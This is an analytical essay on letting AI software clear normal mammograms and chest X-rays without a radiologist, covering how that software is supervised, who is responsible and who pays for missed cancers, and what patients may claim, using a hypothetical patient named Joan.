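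Supervisors can also track what radiologists find when doctors request a second look at an X-ray. If radiologists begin to find more disease in these X-rays, something may be wrong with the software. The requests are not a random sample, so they cannot be used to calculate a miss rate, but they concern the patients most likely to be ill. Breast screening has no referring doctor to make such requests, so other methods of supervision matter more there.

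### Could radiologists take the work back?

Jonas Muff, Vara's chief executive, compares autonomous triage to an autopilot that flies the long, stable stretches, while ATMON tells the radiologists when to take over. The comparison invites an old objection. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge considered operators of industrial plants and aircraft who supervise an automatic system and must step in when it fails. Designers automate the work because they consider people unreliable, she observed, and then rely on those same people in the hardest situations. Her argument runs roughly like this:

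1. An operator keeps a skill by using it.
2. Automation takes away the routine work in which she would use it.
3. She must take over when the automation fails, which is often when the task is unusually difficult.
4. Automation therefore weakens the skill that its own failures call for, and the more reliable it is, the less practice she gets.

Bainbridge added that early automatic systems relied on supervisors who had once done the work by hand, and that later generations would lack that experience. Pilots partly address this problem by practising in simulators, and they also land aircraft regularly. Radiologists would have no set schedule for going back to reading every scan.

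Nash and colleagues raise similar worries about chest X-rays. Radiologists who regularly see normal images stay confident about calling an image normal, but their standards may shift if they see only abnormal ones. The remaining work would also be more complex and tiring. Trainees also need normal images to learn how much healthy people differ. Nash and colleagues argue these points but do not measure any loss of skill.

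The second step of Bainbridge's argument is only partly true for mammograms. In the invented programme, radiologists still read 4,029 mammograms after the exclusion, about 99% of which show no cancer. They would no longer see the easiest normal images, but they would hardly forget what a healthy breast looks like. The Danish software also left most normal chest X-rays for radiologists to read. Losing this skill is a more serious worry at a clinic like the one in Lithuania, where the software reports 80% of the check-up X-rays. Nash and colleagues suggest keeping some normal X-rays in radiologists' lists and having trainees give a second report on cleared ones. The random sample could serve both purposes, as long as the programme does not count a trainee's reading as the audit.

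Capacity is probably a greater obstacle than skill. With double reading, the typical PRAIM site would need about 400 readings a week with the exclusion in place, and about 930 if ATMON returned it to full reading. A programme that adopted the software because it lacked radiologists, or stopped replacing those who retired, would not have the staff for the extra readings, and each week about 265 more women would wait for a result. Radiologists should also recheck the scans that the software cleared before anyone noticed the fault. If the fault went unnoticed for six months, there would be about 6,900 scans to recheck.

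A screening programme can reduce the load by sending fewer invitations for a while, or by having one radiologist read the low-risk scans instead of two. Neighbouring sites can help if the fault lies in one site's scanner, but not if it lies in a software version they all use, because they would all have to return to full reading at the same time.

### When supervision is control

The Royal College of Radiologists recommends that each department name someone responsible for monitoring, who reports regularly to the clinical director. It leaves audit sizes and the thresholds for action to be decided locally. For example, it suggests that if the rate at which AI and radiologists disagree rises from 3% to 8% over two audits, the hospital could review the affected cases and monitor the software more closely, or suspend the software in more serious cases.

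For such arrangements to give people control over a normal-case exclusion, four things have to be true:

- The responsible person can stop the software herself, without needing the manufacturer's consent.
- The information she receives would reveal a serious rise in missed disease early enough to help most of the patients affected.
- The programme has decided in advance which result leads to which action, so that nobody can explain away a bad month.
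- Enough practised radiologists are available to read all new scans and go back over the old ones.

If any of these conditions is missing, the monitoring is mostly record-keeping. A hospital may log every score and software version, which will help an investigator later, and still be unable to protect the next patient. The fourth condition is the easiest to neglect because it costs money every year and nobody sees the benefit until something fails. A programme could test it by returning one site, without warning, to full reading for a week.

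Whether the second condition is met depends on how large a rise in missed cancers counts as serious. A single site that re-reads 5% of its cleared mammograms has control over a tenfold rise, and over faults that visibly change the scores. It has no real control over a doubling, because it would take decades to notice one. A national programme that pools its audits might notice a doubling within months. Before a programme lets the software clear any mammograms, it should therefore work out the smallest rise it could detect within a year. The person who approves the operating point also accepts the risk of any smaller rise.

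## Who is responsible for a missed disease

Whoever approves an operating point accepts that the software will miss some cancers. Suppose a woman called Joan has one of these cancers. Her screening programme has begun to let AI clear mammograms without a radiologist, and in March the software clears hers and she receives a normal result. In September she tells her family doctor that part of her left breast feels thicker than before. The doctor sees the recent result and suggests waiting. The following March, a clinic diagnoses a cancer that has spread to her lymph nodes. Radiologists then look at the old mammogram and see the tumour.

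Joan may ask who is to blame, who will explain what happened, who will pay for the harm and who will stop it happening to other women. These may be different people. Some philosophers think there is nobody she can fairly blame, although it seems someone should be held responsible. They call this a responsibility gap.

### The argument for a gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from the usual rule that whoever controls a machine is responsible for it. A man who burns his house down with a candle is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Similarly, when a manufacturer explains in a manual what a machine will do, control of the machine and responsibility for it pass to the user.

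Matthias argues that machines that learn break this rule. Applied to Joan, his argument goes like this:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if she knew the relevant facts and had control over what caused it.
2. The software learned from examples how to sort mammograms. Nobody wrote the rule that gave Joan's a low score, and nobody can read that rule by looking inside the software.
3. Its makers therefore couldn't predict that it would clear her mammogram.
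4. The programme's staff couldn't predict it either, and none of them saw the image.
5. So nobody had the knowledge and control that responsibility requires.
6. Nobody is responsible for the missed cancer.

One of Matthias's examples is software that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images. Its designers made it very unlikely to overlook cancer, which meant more false alarms. He thinks nobody can justly blame the programmer for a false alarm if the designers did their best and the software's limits were known in advance. He considers having a specialist verify each diagnosis, but rejects this because the software was meant for places without one. Joan's programme can't use that excuse as easily, because it had radiologists and decided that they would not read her mammogram.

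The argument is strongest for machines that keep learning while people use them. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting half an hour on the 34th floor. In the German PRAIM study, by contrast, Vara's screening software changed when the company released an update, and someone can test an update before it clears any scans.

Robert Sparrow (2007), in a paper also called *Killer Robots*, reaches a similar conclusion by ruling out the candidates one at a time. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers are not responsible if they warned the buyers that it might attack the wrong targets, or if it has since learned so much that blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. It is unfair to blame the commander if the machine really chose its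 own target, and it makes no sense to blame the machine, because punishment requires something that can suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is wrong, since we owe even our enemies someone who answers for their deaths.

Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commander to control but not mature enough to be responsible themselves. He means machines with something like beliefs and goals of their own. He accepts that a commander may be responsible for a weapon that is merely unpredictable, as for an artillery shell that lands off target. Screening software is closer to the shell, because it has no goals and only produces a score, and people decide which scores count as normal. Sparrow's argument therefore doesn't excuse Joan's programme from responsibility.

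### What the programme could foresee

Critics of the gap mostly reject the claim that nobody had enough knowledge or control. At the rate in the Córdoba trial, a programme that clears 20,000 scans would clear about 11 women with cancers that double reading would have found. The director who approved the operating point couldn't know that Joan would be one of them, but she knew there would be some. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich similarly argues that a commander who decides whether to release a weapon has control over whether it does harm, even if the weapon selects the target. Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, also denies that technology creates a gap, because he sees responsibility as a flexible process that can adapt to new machines.

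Matthias anticipated the point about error rates. In a footnote, he says that a figure such as "97% of lifts work almost perfectly" is no guarantee against errors and so doesn't help to decide who is responsible for one. He is right that an error rate does not identify a culprit. But the director made a decision about that rate, and she can be asked to defend it. Whether Joan may blame her depends on how she made it:

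- **A careful decision.** The director tested the software on the programme's own scans, compared its misses with those of double reading and had radiologists re-read a sample of the cleared scans. Joan's cancer was one of the expected misses.
- **A careless decision.** The director relied on a brochure and never asked which tumours the software overlooks.
- **A divided failure.** Only the IT manager knew about a scanner update that made small tumours fainter.

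If the director was careless, she is to blame. The scanner update is harder to judge because different people had the knowledge and the authority, and each has a partial excuse. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes splitting the concept of a responsibility gap into two, one about knowledge and one about control, and both matter in the case of the update.

If the director was careful, nobody is to blame. The same is true when two careful radiologists both overlook a faint tumour, and few people would call that a responsibility gap. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) discusses a similar argument by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who point out that a bridge can collapse without anyone being culpable. Society accepts this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply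 that people know what reasonable care means for a bridge but disagree about what it means for AI. Their reply has some force here, because there is no agreed number of scans that a careful director must test, so a careless one can more easily claim that she did enough. That is a reason to agree on a standard before anyone uses the software, but it doesn't show that nobody can be responsible.

Peter Königs accepts that autonomous robots create responsibility gaps but denies that we need to see them as a problem. Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, objects that a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes as little sense as a calamity that bothers nobody. The meaning of the words can't settle this disagreement. People may be troubled by what happened to Joan and still think the exclusion is worth having, because it spares other women false alarms and frees radiologists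 for other patients.

### Many people who owe an answer

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that Joan has too many responsible people to deal with, not too few. He borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver kills a child through no fault of his own. The driver deserves no blame, but he would wrong the child's parents if he called the death bad luck and drove on. Kiener says the parents are entitled to hear from the driver what happened, what care he took and that he takes their loss seriously.

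Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. A person has it if she caused a harm and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if she fully met that obligation. When AI is involved, many people may satisfy both conditions. In Joan's case they could include the engineers who trained the software, the testers who approved it and the director who chose to use it. Kiener also argues that a person's responsibility does not shrink when more people share it. Everyone who satisfies both conditions owes Joan an answer, though those who contributed more may have a stronger duty to give one.

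Kiener and Matthias can both be right, because they address different questions. Matthias asks whom Joan can justly hold responsible when nobody controlled the machine. Kiener asks who must give her an account of what happened, which he thinks a person can owe without being at fault or having foreseen the particular harm. On his view, someone must explain the decision to Joan even if the software made it, though this doesn't tell her whom to blame.

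Joan may still get little from this in practice. If six people each tell her they did their best, she has six partial accounts, and perhaps none explains why no one saw her tumour. Kiener himself thinks the real difficulty is dealing with so many responsible people. A programme could make this easier by asking one person to collect the others' answers and give Joan a full account.

### Four gaps in one case

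Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the debate has focused too much on blame. They distinguish four responsibility gaps, which roughly match Joan's questions, except the one about payment. The last column shows how each gap applies to her case.

| Gap | What is missing | How it might affect Joan |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who did wrong and has no excuse | Everyone involved can say that the miss was unforeseeable or someone else's job |
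| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons to those affected | Nobody can say why her mammogram received a low score |
| Public accountability | A public body that explains its conduct and faces the consequences | The programme refers her to the manufacturer, which treats its methods as a trade secret |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to carry it out | The engineers think only about saving time, or staff who notice a problem don't dare to stop the software |

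These gaps have several causes, some of which don't involve machine learning. Large organisations have long been able to spread a decision over so many people that nobody seems to have made it. AI adds to the number of people involved, including some who work for private companies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci mention private contractors who ran welfare systems for American states and could not or would not explain why those systems had failed.

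The moral accountability gap in Joan's case is smaller than it first appears, although it looks the most distinctive of the gaps. The programme can't explain the software's score in terms she would recognise as reasons, but a radiologist who had missed the tumour might not explain the mistake much better. People also had reasons for deciding that no radiologist would look at the mammogram, and the programme can explain those reasons to Joan and owes her that explanation.

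Public accountability is harder to provide. Vara has not published the limits at which its monitoring system returns a site to radiologists. If Joan's programme uses a system like that and doesn't know the limits either, it can't tell her whether the system should have reacted. A programme can avoid this by buying software only if the manufacturer lets it disclose the limits to patients.

### When a gap might be welcome

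In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher argues that people should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap, and that autonomous machines have the advantage of making this possible. His argument concerns tragic choices, in which every option involves a serious moral loss. He calls the alternative responsibilisation. In a passage quoted in *It Is Not About AI, It’s About Humans*, he describes it as facing the conflict, making a decision and living with the consequences.

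Setting an operating point is a tragic choice, because any setting either misses some cancers or takes up other patients' time and worries them. Radiologists may also be relieved not to carry the memory of a tumour they overlooked at the end of a long day. But the people who set the operating point make the tragic choice, not the software, and if they treated Joan's cancer as the machine's mistake, they would be hiding their own decision.

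*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, by Lang, Nyholm and colleagues (2023), contrasts a radiologist who defers to AI with someone who has already decided to distribute scarce resources by a weighted lottery and lets a computer draw the lots. The lottery's organiser delegates only the carrying out of a decision, whereas the radiologist delegates part of the decision itself. By letting AI exclude normal cases, the programme delegates some of both, because people decide roughly how many missed cancers to accept and the software determines whose cancers are missed.

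Lang and colleagues believe that medical AI creates responsibility gaps, and that these cause serious moral problems if nobody deals with them. They propose that the people involved voluntarily take on some responsibility, even for things they are not strictly to blame for. This suits Joan's case well if the programme and the manufacturer commit themselves before the software clears any scans, because few organisations will volunteer once a patient has hired a lawyer.

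### The person nearest the crash

There is a danger that no one will be held responsible for a harm, and also that the wrong person will be blamed. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although she had little control over it. Blaming her protects the system and the people who built it, just as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a collision.

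In March 2018 a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. US accident investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Uber had also set the car's built-in emergency braking to be off whenever its own software was driving, and some months earlier it had reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one.

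The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at her phone. Investigators named her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak safety procedures and poor supervision of its operators as contributing factors. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

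Vasquez had more control than Elish's term suggests. She had a brake pedal, and the investigators thought that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, so she was partly to blame. But Uber had assigned her to monitor, alone, a car that rarely required intervention, and people are predictably bad at that. The court punished Vasquez, whose mistake was easiest to see, but prosecutors did not charge Uber, which had designed her job.

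A radiologist who had to confirm 300 of the software's normal reports a day would be in a similar position. If she had confirmed Joan's, the programme and the manufacturer could both say that a specialist had checked it. Nash and colleagues report that the instructions for radiology AI typically make the healthcare professional who uses it responsible for all resulting decisions. If a radiologist signs too late to change anything, as may happen in Lithuania, the signature can only assign blame.

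Normal-case exclusion solves this problem for radiologists, since nobody can blame them for a scan they were never shown. In Joan's case, however, the blame may shift to her family doctor. The doctor did make a mistake, because a new thickening in the breast needs investigation even if a mammogram was normal six months earlier. She bears some responsibility for the delay after September, but none for the six months before that or for the software's error. If the programme's inquiry ended with her, it would not examine why the software had cleared a visible tumour.

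Doctors who refer patients for chest X-rays are more open to blame if they can ask for a radiologist's reading, as in the British proposal. If the smoker with the cough turned out to have cancer, a hospital could point out that his doctor had not asked for one. That would be fair only if the report had made clear that software wrote it without considering her note; otherwise, the right to ask would mainly protect the hospital.

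The director could also become a crumple zone. If she answers for the software, as the tracing condition requires, but has no power to stop it, making her responsible only settles in advance who will be blamed.

### Who pays

Joan may need compensation whether or not anyone deserves blame. To get it, she would usually have to claim negligence, which means proving that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this made her outcome worse. When a doctor signs a report, it is fairly clear whose care to examine first. *Digital pathology and artificial intelligence in breast and gynecologic oncology* (2026) says that legal responsibility stays with the pathologist who signs the diagnosis, whatever help AI gave. But nobody signed Joan's report, and Nash and colleagues find it difficult to see how instructions that make the clinician responsible could apply to autonomous AI. They add that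 some people would hold the manufacturer liable and others the hospital, and that there is no established framework for deciding between them. Amy Hong, a radiologist interviewed by RSNA, also gives the lack of a legal framework for findings that AI misses as a reason not to let it report alone.

*AI in Cardiac Imaging*, a British paper, suggests that more of the liability should shift to the manufacturer as the software does more by itself, provided the clinician can prove she used it exactly as intended. The institution that installed the software may also be liable if it had a duty to deploy it properly. This seems the right starting point for Joan's case. The manufacturer should be responsible if the software performs worse than the manufacturer claimed, and the programme should be responsible if it used the software on the wrong scanner, chose a reckless operating point or ignored signs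 that something had changed.

Joan may find it difficult to prove that the exclusion harmed her. The radiologists who saw the tumour on the old mammogram already knew that she had cancer, which makes a tumour easier to find. In the simulation by Bernstein and colleagues, radiologists had also missed more than a third of the cancers that the model cleared at its looser threshold. If a radiologist would have missed Joan's cancer too, the exclusion did not harm her. A fairer test would be to mix her mammogram with many others and give them to radiologists who don't know about her case. She would also have to show that earlier treatment would have helped.

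*AI in Cardiac Imaging* notes that patients may also be unable to prove how an algorithm caused their injury if nobody can explain its decisions. It discusses a legal principle that requires the manufacturer to rebut the claim when the facts speak for themselves. This would help patients if software cleared a scan showing an obvious tumour, but less if the tumour was so faint that a careful specialist might have missed it.

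### New European rules for software

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, gives patients like Joan another way to claim. It makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defective products even if they were not careless, and it explicitly includes software and AI systems. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company doesn't, the court presumes the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or its link to the injury if the patient shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

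The new rules cover products that reach the market or enter service after that date, and the 1985 directive still applies to older ones. A substantial update can count as a new product. Vara received its certificate in September 2026, so the rules for a missed cancer could depend on which version cleared the scan.

Joan would still need to prove that the software was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. The manufacturer could argue that nobody expects software to find every cancer and that the software's miss rate was as advertised. Joan could reply that women are entitled to expect it to find a tumour that almost any specialist would have seen. Both arguments are reasonable. If courts accept the manufacturer's, the directive will protect women only from software that performs worse than advertised.

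The directive doesn't help her much against the screening programme, because it mainly covers manufacturers. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to sue those who used AI carelessly, and would have let courts presume in some cases that the carelessness led to the AI's harmful output. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims against hospitals and programmes therefore still depend on national law. This leaves patients with more help against manufacturers than against programmes, even though programmes make many of the decisions that matter most in normal-case exclusion, such as which scans to re-read.

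### What jurors think of radiologists and AI

In the United States, a jury may decide claims over a missed disease. For a 2025 study, *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked members of the public to imagine they were jurors in a case against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain-bleed case, nearly three-quarters sided with the patient if AI had flagged the bleed, compared with half if AI had missed it too. Participants who read that AI had also missed the abnormality were not clearly more lenient than those who read about a radiologist working without AI.

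These were individual opinions about short written cases, whereas real jurors hear evidence from both sides and discuss it. The results still suggest that radiologists who work with AI have a legal reason to follow it when it flags something, even if they think it is wrong. Normal-case exclusion removes that pressure for the cleared scans, because no radiologist reads them. But we can't tell from the study what jurors would do when there is no radiologist to sue. They might blame the manufacturer, the hospital, or a doctor like Joan's who trusted the normal result.

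### Paying without finding fault

If the director was careful and the software performed as promised, Joan may lose both a negligence claim and a product claim. Matthias notes that when an accident is nobody's fault, society can share the cost through taxes and insurance. Denmark already compensates many injured patients without proof of fault, and one of its tests is whether an experienced specialist would have acted differently. A similar test would suit normal-case exclusion. If most radiologists found the tumour in a blind re-reading, Joan would receive compensation from a fund that the manufacturer and the programme pay into. The programme saves money by not having radiologists read these scans, so it seems fair for some of that money to go to the women it harms.

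Such a fund would also make it easier to learn from her case, because staff could admit a mistake without risking a lawsuit. Anyone who has been reckless should still be blamed, and the fund doesn't relieve anyone of the duty to prevent a repetition. As soon as the programme learns of Joan's cancer, and before any court decides who was at fault, the director needs to find out whether the same software version or scanner has led to other false normal results, and have radiologists re-read the scans most likely to be affected.

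## What individual patients may claim

Compensation and re-reading help Joan only after the harm. She could also say that the programme should never have let software clear her mammogram alone, even if doing so improves results on average. She could be making any of four claims: that the programme should have told her, that it should have let her refuse, that a person should have made the decision, or that it must not make her worse off to benefit others. A programme might owe her some of these things and not others.

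### Knowing that nobody looked

A woman's consent to a screening X-ray has never covered everything that happens to the image, such as which archive stores it or which specialists read it. *How Could Artificial Intelligence Change the Doctor–Patient Relationship?* finds no precedent for asking patients' permission before using a diagnostic technology, but warns that silence about AI could undermine trust in informed consent. Patients differ on whether they want to be told. In a focus group for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, one man said of his doctor's AI, "It's his tool, he doesn't need to tell me." Another patient wanted to know whether AI had influenced the doctor's opinion.

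Of the 18 radiologists in *From resistance to reliance*, ten wanted patients to be informed about the use of AI and able to consent. Five saw no need to disclose AI as long as a radiologist reviewed the results, but under normal-case exclusion no radiologist reviews the scans that AI clears. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* proposes that disclosure should depend on how much the AI matters to the decision. By that standard, a programme should certainly tell patients when software is the only reader of their scans.

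Saying nothing would also leave many women falsely believing that radiologists had read their mammograms. *Artificial intelligence and breast cancer screening in Serbia* (Jovanović, Vukićević and colleagues, 2026) reports on two focus groups held with 17 women in August 2024. Few knew exactly who reads a mammogram. Some thought several radiologists always read it, and others thought a second radiologist looked only if the first suspected a problem. A woman who believes that specialists have cleared her mammogram may wait longer to report a new lump, and her doctor may be slower to investigate it, as Joan's was.

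Briody, Singh and colleagues surveyed patients at one hospital for *Disclosure of AI Use in Radiology*, and 96% of respondents wanted to be told if AI interpreted their images. The survey was voluntary, so it may have attracted people with strong views.

*Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics* suggests telling patients, "An AI system will assist your clinician; a human remains responsible for your care." The first half would be untrue for every woman whose scan the software clears without a radiologist. In *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, the ethicists Ploug and Holm (2023) want patients to know what data a system uses, how it may be biased, how well it performs and how work is divided between it and health professionals. An invitation based on the Córdoba trial could say that software reports nearly two-thirds of scans without a radiologist,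 and that two radiologists would have found a cancer in about one in 1,800 of those.

Joan's claim to be told is strong, even though this information might put some women off screening. Women need it before they can make any of the other claims, and providing it places almost no burden on other patients.

### Refusing the exclusion

Patients may refuse treatment for any reason. According to *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement*, it is less clear whether they may refuse to let AI analyse slides of their tissue, since professionals normally decide how to process samples and which tests to run. A woman who objects to AI clearing her scan without a radiologist is asking a radiologist to do extra work, not refusing something done to her body, so the right to refuse treatment does not by itself justify her request.

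Ploug and Holm argue on political grounds that a patient should be able to insist that only doctors diagnose her, because this lets her act as a citizen on her concerns about the place of AI in society. Her concerns must be rational, and she must be able to defend them in terms that other citizens could accept. She doesn't have to show that the software is inaccurate. But a political concern usually entitles a citizen to a vote and a public voice, and it is not obvious why it should also entitle her to a separate service that other patients help to pay for.

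*Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, which concerns language models, argues that a patient's refusal is less compelling if the hospital would have to keep parallel staff or workflows to honour it. In Córdoba, double reading took two readings per woman and the AI strategy took an average of 0.73, so each refusal would add about 1.3 readings, or little more than a minute of a radiologist's time. If 5% of women refused and their scores were typical, the programme would lose about 5% of its saving in readings. If 25% refused, it would lose about 10,000 readings, or 166 hours.

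The refusal rate is probably closer to the lower figure. *Patient Views on the Use of AI for Chest X-Ray Assessment* (Kyeremeh, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2022 survey of 175 patients at an Aberdeen hospital. Of those who answered the question, a quarter wanted the opportunity to opt out, 45% said they did not need it and most of the rest didn't know. Some of those who wanted the option might not use it.

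Ploug and Holm acknowledge that a woman who refuses AI gives up its benefits along with its risks. On the Córdoba figures, refusing AI altogether would leave her with a method that found about one fewer cancer per 1,000 women. She would do better to refuse only the clearance, so that a radiologist reads her scan whatever its score and still has the software's help. She would still accept a higher risk of a false alarm.

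Ploug and Holm also defend the opposite choice. They think a patient should have a right to a fully automated decision if it is likely to be better for her. A woman who dreads false alarms could then ask that no radiologist read her mammogram if the AI scores it as low-risk.

An opt-out is unlikely to help all patients equally. The legal scholar Aziz Huq describes a similar problem with grades in Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* If mainly wealthy parents appeal against their children's correct low grades, human reviewers may wrongly raise some of them and so increase the total number of errors. In screening, the extra readings would go to the women who read the leaflet closely and know what to ask for, whether or not they were at greatest risk.

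A right to refuse AI also requires someone to read the scan instead. Respondents to *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)* wondered whether refusal would still be possible once AI was standard and people had lost the skill. For now, the radiologists a programme keeps in case the software fails could also read scans for women who refuse. A member of the public in *Radiology artificial intelligence for prioritized imaging and diagnosis of lung cancer* thought patients should have a choice only until the AI had proved itself. Ending the choice then seems premature, because it adds little work while few people refuse. But if so many women refused that patients with symptoms had to wait longer, the programme could reasonably limit the choice.

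### Asking for a second opinion

Ploug and Holm prefer a right to a second opinion, which lets a patient keep the benefits of AI and correct its mistakes. They think the opinion could come from a different, independent AI system instead of a doctor. The system has to be different because the same software repeats its mistake when given the same scan, whereas a doctor who looks again may change her mind.

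This right works poorly for false normal results. Ploug and Holm themselves note that patients typically seek a second opinion when much is at stake and they have a reason for doubt. The smoker with a cough and his doctor have a reason, but Joan had none until September, and by then she needed an examination more than another reading of an old mammogram. A screening programme could instead run a second, independent AI on every scan that the first one clears, without waiting for a patient to ask. This would help only if the two AIs missed different tumours.

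### A decision by someone she never meets

Joan's third claim is that a person should have decided. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) considers four possible grounds for such a right and concludes that none justifies it in general. Huq writes about governments that use machines to hand out benefits or penalties, but his four grounds also apply to medicine. The table shows how each applies to the two kinds of scan.

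| Possible ground | Joan's mammogram | The smoker's chest X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy across the population | Trials can compare readers with software | Trials can compare them, if they count what readers learn from the referral |
| Taking part and hearing reasons | She never meets the readers, who give no reasons for a normal result | His doctor describes his symptoms, and the report can respond to them |
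| Individual consideration | A reader looks at her image but knows little else about her | A reader can take account of his smoking and weight loss |
| Wider effects on society | Radiologists may lose skills | Radiologists may lose skills |

The accuracy argument can work against the patient who makes it. Huq describes how Flint, Michigan, under pressure from residents, gave up a highly effective program for locating defective water pipes and went back to human judgment, which found far fewer.

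A person can, however, correct a machine's mistake. Huq retells the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance after an automated background check. The error was discovered only because one conscientious official looked into it. But Taylor knew that she had been refused. A right to appeal to a person would be less help to a woman with a false normal result, because she would have no reason to appeal until she fell ill.

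The women in the Serbian focus groups gave other reasons for preferring a doctor. One mentioned emotions and empathy, and another said a patient can help guide the doctor during the examination. These are good reasons to want a doctor in the room, but radiologists read screening mammograms without the patient present. The participants may also have imagined a better service than they would get. Serbia's programme prescribes two independent readers, but a radiologist from a small town told Jovanović and colleagues that her hospital has only one, and that its radiologists usually read mammograms at night and often on Sundays.

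Solove and Matsumi (2024) are more sympathetic to human decisions. They argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms can't yet handle and perhaps never will, and that automation changes a decision by favouring what can be expressed as data. This argument is persuasive when a judge is passing sentence. But in screening, the hardest moral question is how many missed cancers to accept in return for fewer false alarms, and people answer it when they choose the operating point. The smoker has a better case, since software that scores only his image leaves out his symptoms.

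Huq suggests that the dispute is about when people take part, since they are also involved in machine decisions, but earlier. He proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which would also protect privacy, equality and fair procedure. For Joan, this would mean software that someone has tested on women like her and on scanners like the one used for her. That is a better safeguard than a tired reader, though it doesn't give her the comfort of knowing that somebody looked at her scan. Losing that comfort would be regrettable, but it is hard to see how it could outweigh another patient's earlier diagnosis.

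### What women mean by human control

People in Britain often hear that 80% of the public support AI in radiology and only 5% support autonomous AI. Nash and colleagues repeat both figures, but the article they cite for them appeared in 2023, before anyone had conducted the survey. The original source is the Royal College of Radiologists' *The Future of AI in Healthcare* (2025). The polling company J.L. Partners questioned 1,021 adults in Great Britain online in December 2024 and asked which view was closest to their own:

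- 39% wanted a radiologist to examine the scan with AI as a tool.
- 36% wanted AI to work independently and a doctor to check its results afterwards.
- 13% wanted doctors to work without AI.
- 5% wanted AI to examine scans and detect illness without a radiologist.
- 7% didn't know.

The 80% appears to be the sum of the three answers that accept AI, so it includes the 5%. More importantly, none of the answers included a normal-case exclusion, in which radiologists still read every scan that the software doesn't clear. In the Aberdeen survey, which has the same limitation, only eight of 163 patients wanted AI to report X-rays alone. Neither survey measured how many people would accept software that clears only normal scans.

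*How should artificial intelligence be used in breast screening?* (Popic, Marinovich and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 40 Australian women. Between August and October 2022, the women watched three short videos about AI and breast screening, then joined one of eight 90-minute online discussions. They compared four arrangements: AI that helps two radiologists, AI that replaces one of them, AI that clears low-risk mammograms, and AI that reads every mammogram alone.

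All the groups rejected AI alone and were divided over the other three options. Views varied most on letting AI clear low-risk mammograms, because the women understood human control differently. Some wanted case-level oversight, in which a person decides about every mammogram. Others accepted system-level oversight, saying that people could keep control by setting a cautious threshold and using their expertise on the complex, high-risk scans. Some opponents of AI clearance suggested that radiologists re-read a subset of the cleared scans, so the two positions can be similar in practice.

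Better trial results would not persuade everyone. Women who already thought that a person should read every mammogram did not change their minds when shown evidence of safety, while those open to less human reading often found the evidence convincing. The more a woman wanted to avoid false alarms, the more likely she was to favour letting AI clear scans or replace one reader. Popic and colleagues did not count how many women held each view, their participants were younger and more educated than Australian women of screening age, and the discussions took place years before the Córdoba results. The study therefore can't show what most women want, but it does show that informed women can accept an exclusion without feeling that they have given up human control.

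### Joan's complaint and everyone else's

A woman who accepts the exclusion in principle may still object when it harms her. In the German PRAIM study, leaving the mammograms tagged normal unread would have spared 1,885 women a false alarm but missed 20 cancers, which may be unfair to the women who had them.

Contractualists compare individuals' objections to a policy one at a time, and don't let many small benefits add up to outweigh one person's grave loss. They therefore wouldn't add up benefits and harms to decide whether sparing so many women is worth 20 missed cancers. In the version that the philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out in his 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*, a policy is wrong if someone could reasonably reject every principle that permits it. Contractualists disagree, however, about when to compare objections.

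If the harm is judged afterwards, Joan has the stronger objection, because her cancer went untreated for a year. None of the women who had false alarms suffered a comparable loss, however many of them there were. The programme should therefore keep its human readers.

Johann Frick is among the philosophers who defend judging social risks in advance, which here means before anyone knows whose cancer the software will miss. A German woman whose mammogram the software tags as normal has a one in 7,700 chance of missing a diagnosis she would otherwise have received and a one in 82 chance of avoiding a false alarm. She may also benefit if radiologists have more time for her when she is ill. If this trade-off is good for each woman, those running the programme can justify it to every one of them, including Joan on the morning of her scan.

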